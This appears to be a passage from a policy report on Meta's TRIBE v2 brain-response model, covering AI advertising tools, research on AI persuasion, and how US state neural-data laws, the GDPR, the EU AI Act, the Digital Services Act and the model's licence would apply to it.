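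Meta is also automating the production of advertisements. Hale (2026) reported in June that advertisers would need to supply only context and guidance, and Meta's platform would do the rest (*Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). The features included new ways to test advertisements and generate text, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026). By October, Meta was also testing a feature that gives advertisers insights into their creative material, Hutchinson reported in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*. A system that writes advertisements, tests them on users and learns from the results can already carry out the loop that critics fear, without a model of the brain.

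Language models can also change people's opinions directly. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Training the models to persuade increased their persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

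One of those training methods closely resembles the bank's selection of advertisements. The language model wrote several possible replies, and a second model chose the one it expected to be most persuasive. But the second model had learned to predict persuasion from measured changes in people's opinions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI shifted support for election candidates more than traditional video advertisements typically do. The evidence that these methods could be used for mass manipulation is much stronger than the evidence for TRIBE v2, although people who agree to a conversation in an experiment may pay more attention than people scrolling through a feed.

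### Where a brain model could still help

A predicted brain response would be most useful where there are few or no clicks to count. A film studio can't show a trailer to the public before its release without revealing it, and a small company may get too little traffic for a useful test. Cinema advertisements and posters get no clicks. Real brain scans are a slow and expensive alternative. MindReader puts scanner time at about $600 an hour and a full study of people watching films or similar material at $150,000 to $300,000.

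TRIBE v2 has competitors before its launch. INFORMS's *New Research Cracks the Code on Selling Power of TikTok Video Ads* (2025) describes an algorithm that predicts which influencer advertisements will increase sales. It locates the product on the screen and estimates how engaging that part of the picture is. The researchers developed it with around 20,000 TikTok advertisements and found that many popular ones did not sell the product, because influencers often promoted themselves instead. TRIBE v2 would be badly suited to this method because its predictions depend little on where things are in the picture.

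Anyone who runs TRIBE v2 on a video also has V-JEPA 2's description of the images, because TRIBE v2 needs it as input. With enough past advertisements and sales figures, a company could train a forecast directly on that description, without predicting brain responses. Predicted responses would help only if the brain scans added information missing from the company's own records. This is most plausible for a company that has few records or is entering an unfamiliar market. Rodrigues's memory tests give this idea only mixed support.

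A platform could also use the model as a first filter. Suppose it generates 1,000 versions of an advertisement, keeps the 20 with the highest predicted responses and tests only those on users. With a ρ of 0.1, those 20 would be about 0.24 standard deviations better than average. Filtering would save some testing and expose fewer users to poor advertisements, and the live test would catch many of the versions that the model had scored too high. But a filter based on past clicks could do the same, and a large platform already has the data to build one.

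### Whether Meta uses TRIBE v2 in its products

Meta has not announced that it uses TRIBE v2, or any model derived from it, to help rank posts or to help choose or write advertisements. Meta did not name advertising as a use when it released the model, and Wang's reported remarks about TRIBE did not mention advertising.

Meta doesn't appear to have ruled out such a use, either. King's remark that the company's work was "not at all towards products" was about its brain-to-text research. When news organisations reported that Meta was considering Google's Gemini for its advertising business, Meta denied it and said it used Google's models only for comparison. Meta has made no similar statement about TRIBE v2, but this is weak evidence of anything, because no major news organisation seems to have reported that Meta uses the model in advertising.

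The claim that Meta has commercial plans for TRIBE v2 is therefore speculation based on the company's incentives. The business site Xpert.Digital argues that Meta releases models openly to make complementary products cheap and increase demand for its core product, advertising. The site puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $200.9 billion. With revenue that large, even a tiny improvement in advertising would be worth a great deal, so Meta has good reason to try the model internally. But it has the same incentive to try any other method of improving its forecasts, and would have little reason to keep one that did no better than its click data.

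Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Meta had run such a trial, because a predicted brain response could be one of many inputs to a ranking system and users would see only a slightly different feed. Reliable evidence would probably have to come from Meta's own disclosures, an employee, or a regulator with the power to demand documents.

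## How the law treats brain data, predictions and influence

A regulator would need a law that some use of TRIBE v2 might break before demanding documents from Meta. Most candidates are privacy laws, which protect information about identifiable people. They can cover a scan of a person's brain, and sometimes a prediction about that person, but not a prediction about viewers in general. Laws against manipulation don't always depend on personal data, so they could apply to a video that an advertiser tuned with the released model. However, it would be hard to prove that the video distorted anyone's decisions.

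### Neural data in four American states

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have each added neural data to an existing privacy law. Sean Pauzauskie is medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, the campaign group that sponsored California's bill. He told KFF Health News in 2025 that the spirit of the first three laws was to protect the data itself, not to regulate any algorithm that might use it.

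California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2025, covers information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and "not inferred from nonneural information". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1223* (2024), counts fMRI as a neural measurement even though it tracks only blood flow and oxygen. The analysis gives pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate as examples of non-neural information. The committee considered excluding inferences from such information necessary because all human behaviour comes from the nervous system, so any measurement of a person might otherwise count as sensitive.

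TRIBE v2's average predictions fall outside both parts of this definition because nobody measures the viewer's nervous system and the model's only input is a film, which is non-neural. Although Meta built the model from measurements of real brains, the statute protects information obtained by measuring "a consumer's" nervous system, and an average prediction about a new film is not a measurement of anyone.

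A model fine-tuned on Ana's scan is a harder case. The scan is neural data, but the model's predictions combine what it learned from the scan with a film she may never have seen. The definition doesn't settle whether those predictions are neural data too. A court could decide that they are, because they would be different if her brain had responded differently, or that they aren't, because nobody measured her response to the film.

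The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026, does not exclude inferences. However, it defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system", so a prediction made from a film alone would not qualify. Unlike the other three laws, it leaves out the peripheral nerves, which connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body, so it probably would not cover the muscle signals that Meta's wristband records.

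Colorado's law came first, in August 2024. Its main limit is that Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) classes neural data as "biological data", which covers only data used, or intended for use, "for identification purposes". Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that this covers many consumer products, because companies don't currently use neural data to identify people. The fingerprinting study showed that researchers can match people's scans, but an advertiser measuring reactions to a commercial doesn't need to. The act's opening declaration lists neural data separately from biological data, without the identification limit, which gives a lawyer some room to argue for a wider reading.

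Montana's *SB 163* (2025), in force since October 2025, has the broadest definition of neural data. It includes "data associated with neural activity", the wording most likely to cover a predicted brain response, though it too excludes non-neural information. But the law also applies to the narrowest range of organisations, covering only those that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. Victory suggests that legislators may have carried this limit over by accident from the genetic privacy law they were amending.

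| State | In force since | Main limit | Would it protect a scan of Ana held by a technology company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Identification purposes | Probably only if the company meant to identify her |
| California | January 2025 | No inferences from non-neural information | Yes |
| Montana | October 2025 | Organisations that handle genetic data | Only if the company also handled genetic data |
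| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central nervous system only | Yes |

Montana's law also comes closest to addressing the advertising worry directly, because it requires a covered organisation to get express consent for "marketing to a consumer based on the consumer's genetic or neurotechnology data". But an advertiser who tunes a clip with TRIBE v2 uses none of the consumer's own data, so even a covered organisation would not need consent.

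These laws would also give little protection to the volunteers whose scans trained the model. Connecticut exempts universities, non-profits and data from regulated research on human subjects, and Montana exempts research that follows federal rules and has the participant's express consent.

### Predictions about a named person

Ordinary privacy law covers more than the neural-data provisions do. California's privacy act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, "psychological trends" or attitudes. The California Attorney General (2022) concluded in an opinion that the act gives consumers a right to know the inferences a business generates about them internally, unless the business can show that an exception applies. If Meta predicted Ana's brain responses from her viewing history and stored the predictions in her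 profile, she could probably ask to see them, even though they would not be neural data.

Connecticut has given people a similar right since July 2026, with an exception for trade secrets. Companies may not always comply. Drawing on its work with consumers, the privacy group EPIC reported in its *Delaware Testimony in Support of H.B. 380* that many businesses leave inferences out when people ask for their data.

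Stopping a prediction would help people much more than seeing it, but Connecticut gives them only a limited right to do so. The state's definition of profiling includes automated predictions of a person's preferences, interests or behaviour. But people can opt out of profiling only when it contributes to an automated decision about something like a loan, housing, a job or health care, which doesn't include choosing Ana's next video. They can separately opt out of targeted advertising, but the definition excludes advertisements based on what someone does on a company's own sites and apps, so Meta could still use what Ana watches on Instagram to choose the advertisements she sees there.

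Delaware went further on 2 September 2026, when Governor Matt Meyer signed a law that adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), inferences also count as sensitive data when companies use them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company will need a person's consent to process sensitive data, and can process it only when reasonably necessary for a purpose the company has disclosed.

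A predicted brain response for Ana might count as an inference that reveals neural data. Meta could reply that the prediction reveals only what a measurement might have shown. The law would apply more clearly if Meta used the prediction to infer something else on the list, such as a mental health condition. In either case, the prediction would have to be about Ana, not the average viewer.

### Chile, Vermont and UNESCO

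Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to say that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that Emotiv stored his brain data on its servers, kept it for research, and didn't let him export his own recordings without a paid licence.

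Emotiv answered that Girardi had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The court also held that using such data for scientific research requires specific consent, which a customer doesn't give just by using a product.

The ruling is a strong precedent in Chile for people whose brain activity a company has recorded. It would help Ana if Meta scanned her and reused the scan without asking. It doesn't help much against TRIBE v2's average predictions, because there is no recording of the person affected for a court to order deleted. The constitutional phrase about information from brain activity might be stretched to cover a model trained on scans, but the Emotiv case didn't raise that question.

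Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 May, recognises a right to protection from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity". The act defines none of its terms, and read literally, this could include any advertisement, because everything people watch changes their brain activity. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* notes that the act also gives businesses no duties and people no specific way to enforce the right.

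Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) describes an earlier version of the Vermont act that would have barred using a brain-computer interface to bypass conscious decision-making without specific written consent. The legislature dropped the provision from the final act and told an advisory council to recommend definitions and further protections by January 2027. A separate Vermont privacy law will treat neural data as sensitive from 2028.

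In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, transparency, and better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It also covers marketing that tries to influence people while they sleep. The recommendation is addressed to governments and is not binding, so nobody could sue Meta for ignoring it. It mainly covers technology that reads or alters a person's nervous system. A government that wanted to regulate advertisements tuned with predictions of an average brain response could draw on its principles, but would have to write the rule itself.

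### When European law treats an inference as sensitive

The GDPR covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes predictions about that person, even wrong ones, but not predictions about the average viewer.

Stricter rules apply to certain categories of data, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Neither brain activity nor emotion is a separate category. A scan of Ana's brain would often count as health data because of what it could reveal about her, but a prediction that she will enjoy a comedy clip is ordinary personal data.

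Information can fall into the stricter categories because of what people can infer from it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that required some officials to publish details about their partners. It held that a partner's name can be sensitive data because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court added that it doesn't matter whether the sensitive information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

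Suppose Meta predicted Ana's responses to sad videos and inferred that she was depressed. The inference would be health data even if she was well, and Meta would need her explicit consent or another narrow exception to use it. This protects her more than California's neural-data provision does, because it depends on what the information reveals, not on how Meta got it. She could also object to any profiling for direct marketing, and Meta would have to stop.

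### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act is the law that most directly addresses the manipulation argument. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the ban's other conditions are met. The ban applies whether or not a system uses personal data, so a company can't avoid it by using only average predictions.

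If a gambling company generated a thousand versions of an advertisement, scored them with TRIBE v2 and showed the public the version that scored best, a regulator would have to prove three things.

The technique must be of a prohibited kind. The advertisement is in plain view, so it isn't subliminal like a hidden message, although a regulator could argue that viewers are unaware of how it affects them. It is also hard to call the advertisement purposefully manipulative if the company chose the highest-scoring clip without knowing why it scored well. The wording also requires the AI system to deploy the technique, but TRIBE v2 only ranks the clips, and the company decides to show one. The regulator would have a better case against an automated system that generated, ranked and delivered the advertisements.

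The technique must also materially distort behaviour, by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the earlier example of the bank's ten clips, about one click in 68 would not have happened without the selection. The selection changed behaviour, but it may not have impaired anyone's decision, because a clearer explanation of the product could have had the same effect. To test for impairment, a regulator would need something like the experiment with good and poor savings accounts described earlier.

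Finally, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Serious gambling losses could qualify, but opening a slightly worse savings account probably wouldn't. Under the act's introductory text, common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

A case against someone using TRIBE v2 would probably fail to prove distortion, because nobody has shown that tuning a video with the model changes what people do. If someone did develop a method that worked, a company using it to sell something harmful could face a fine under the ban of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Seven percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $14 billion.

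A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It would be more relevant to an advertiser who aimed tuned clips at insecure teenagers. The act's rules on emotion recognition are less relevant because they cover systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, whereas TRIBE v2's input is a film.

The act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. TRIBE v2, as Meta released it, has a good claim to this exemption. An advertising tool that a marketing company built on the model would not have a good claim, because its purpose would no longer be solely scientific. The same would be true if Meta put the model into its own advertising system.

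### Feeds and advertisements under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, with extra duties for the largest, including Facebook and Instagram. It bans platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The usual targets are misleading buttons and menus that make it hard to cancel. It is less clear whether the ban covers the order of posts in a feed. The ban also does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's consumer law on unfair commercial practices already covers.

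The disclosure rules may be more useful. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. Meta would have to tell European users if predicted brain responses became one of the main parameters in Instagram's ranking, but it might not have to if they were a minor input among hundreds. The European Commission can demand data and explanations about a large platform's algorithms, so it is one of the few outsiders able to find out whether such predictions are used at all.

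The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. This wouldn't protect users from TRIBE v2, because a platform can rank videos by their average predicted response without profiling anyone. The act also bans using profiling to target advertisements at children, or at anyone on the basis of sensitive data. These bans restrict how a platform chooses the audience for an advertisement, so they wouldn't stop it from using TRIBE v2 to help choose the advertisement itself.

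Each year, large platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, children and users' mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors then check whether they complied. A plan to rank feeds by predicted brain response would fit naturally into such an assessment. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this duty applies before anyone has proved harm, though platforms have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a reasonable response.

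### What the model's licence prevents

Meta released the paper, weights and code under CC BY-NC, a standard Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy, adapt and share the material if they credit Meta and don't use it commercially. The licence defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

Whether the licence allows a use depends on its purpose, not on who the user is. A scientist at an advertising firm could legitimately use the model to study the visual cortex, while a charity that sold brain scores to advertisers would probably break the terms. The licence contains nothing about manipulation or privacy. Volunteers for a political campaign could argue that using the model to choose the most frightening clip about a dam is not a commercial use, and a government choosing propaganda could argue the same.

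As the owner, Meta can use TRIBE v2 in its products, subject to any rights others hold in the material used to build it, and can sell commercial licenses to anyone else. Its license to other users is irrevocable, so Meta couldn't withdraw the released version from people who follow the terms.

Enforcement is up to Meta as well. Viewers who dislike an advertisement can't sue its maker for breaking a licence between the maker and Meta. Someone who breaks the terms automatically loses permission, but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Meta's legal position is also not completely secure, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. The licence is a weak safeguard for the public. It discourages established companies from building openly on the model, but stopping the small tools already on sale depends on Meta's interest in pursuing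 them.

### Proposals to close the gaps

Morrison Foerster reports that some state bills introduced in 2026 would widen the definition of neural data to expressly include information derived from non-neural sources such as behaviour. A prediction of Ana's brain response from her viewing history would then count as neural data. Victory's analysis supports part of the reasoning for this, because heart rate, breathing and speech can reveal as much about someone's emotions as a brain recording can.

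But Victory also shows how such a definition could become unworkable. Typing involves the nervous system, so a broad enough law would make every record of typing sensitive. Captain Compliance's *Delaware HB 380* reports a similar objection from industry groups, who argue that the Delaware law's wording on inferences could bring routine analytics and online shopping data under rules meant for much more sensitive information. Victory argues that legislators should decide which uses or outcomes worry them instead of relying on the source of the data. That seems right for TRIBE v2, since even the widest definition of Ana's neural data would not include a prediction about people in general.

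Other proposals limit what companies may do with brain data once they have it. *Legislative Update and Authorization of CPPA Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2025) describes a California bill, SB 44, that would let businesses use neural data only for the purpose for which they collected it. A company could not, for example, record someone's brain activity for a meditation app and then use the recording to train an advertising model. But the bill kept California's exclusion for inferences from non-neural information, so it would not restrict the use of TRIBE v2's predictions.

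In September 2025, three U.S. senators concerned about neurotechnology introduced the MIND Act, which would order a study before any new rules for companies.

 

Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* says the bill defines neural data as information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system with neurotechnology, but also covers "other related data", such as biometric and behavioural information. According to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would report on gaps in existing law, good practice for companies and any extra powers it needs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) adds that the White House science office would then write binding guidance on federal agencies' own use of neurotechnology. Because the bill covers related data, the FTC's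 study could consider predictions like TRIBE v2's, but the bill itself wouldn't restrict them. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026.

Naveen's proposals deal with brain models more directly. Disclosing the training data would help the volunteers, and audits of models fine-tuned on identifiable people would help someone in Ana's position. His third proposal, a clear legal boundary between encoding research and the use of decoders, would protect scientists from rules written for mind reading. But it could leave out the use that worries people most, because a company that tunes advertisements with TRIBE v2 is using an encoder commercially. A boundary between research and deployment, whichever kind of model is involved, would cover that use better.

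Legislators could also require a platform to disclose when it uses predicted brain responses to rank posts or choose advertisements. This would cover average predictions without changing the definition of neural data, and would not burden researchers. But the rule would apply to only one method, so a platform that got the same result from click data would have nothing to disclose, even though it might influence users much more.

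Businesses argue that new privacy rules add cost and uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Delaware Privacy Letter HB380* called the bill's test for transferring sensitive data "technically complex and burdensome" and warned that another provision would make compliance harder, particularly for small businesses. A law that required fresh consent for every reuse of an old scan could similarly burden researchers, since many volunteers would be hard to trace. Research exemptions reduce this problem, but they also let a company develop a model as research and decide later whether to use it in a product. A rule that applied from the start of commercial use would avoid most of the burden on science.

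Another objection is that consumer law already covers the serious cases. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. State attorneys general have similar powers. In late August 2026, Delaware's attorney general announced the state's share of a $12.1 billion settlement between Meta and multiple states over the company's sharing of Facebook users' information with third parties. Existing law is also well suited to companies that sell TRIBE v2 scores as measurements of persuasion or purchase intent without evidence, because they may be deceiving their customers.

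Consumer law is less useful against a small influence spread over many people. If a tuned advertisement costs each of a million viewers a few cents, the total is large, but few would notice and nobody would have much reason to complain. One response is to let people sue for a fixed sum without proving a financial loss. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that two Illinois bills would give people a right to sue, and Morrison Foerster says one of them provides for fixed damages. But such lawsuits would concern neural data, so they wouldn't reach an advertiser who had used only an average prediction.

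Any American law that restricts how people choose their words or images would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, because it limited particular speakers and messages without sufficient justification. A ban on tuning political advertisements by predicted brain response would be at least as vulnerable, especially while there is no evidence that the tuning works. A disclosure rule would be more likely to survive, though courts sometimes strike those down too.

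Congress could also override the state laws. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that the proposed federal SECURE Data Act would prevent states from passing stronger protections as technology changes. A single national standard would spare companies from complying with several definitions of neural data, but it could displace Delaware's rule on inferences, the state provision most likely to cover a prediction about Ana.
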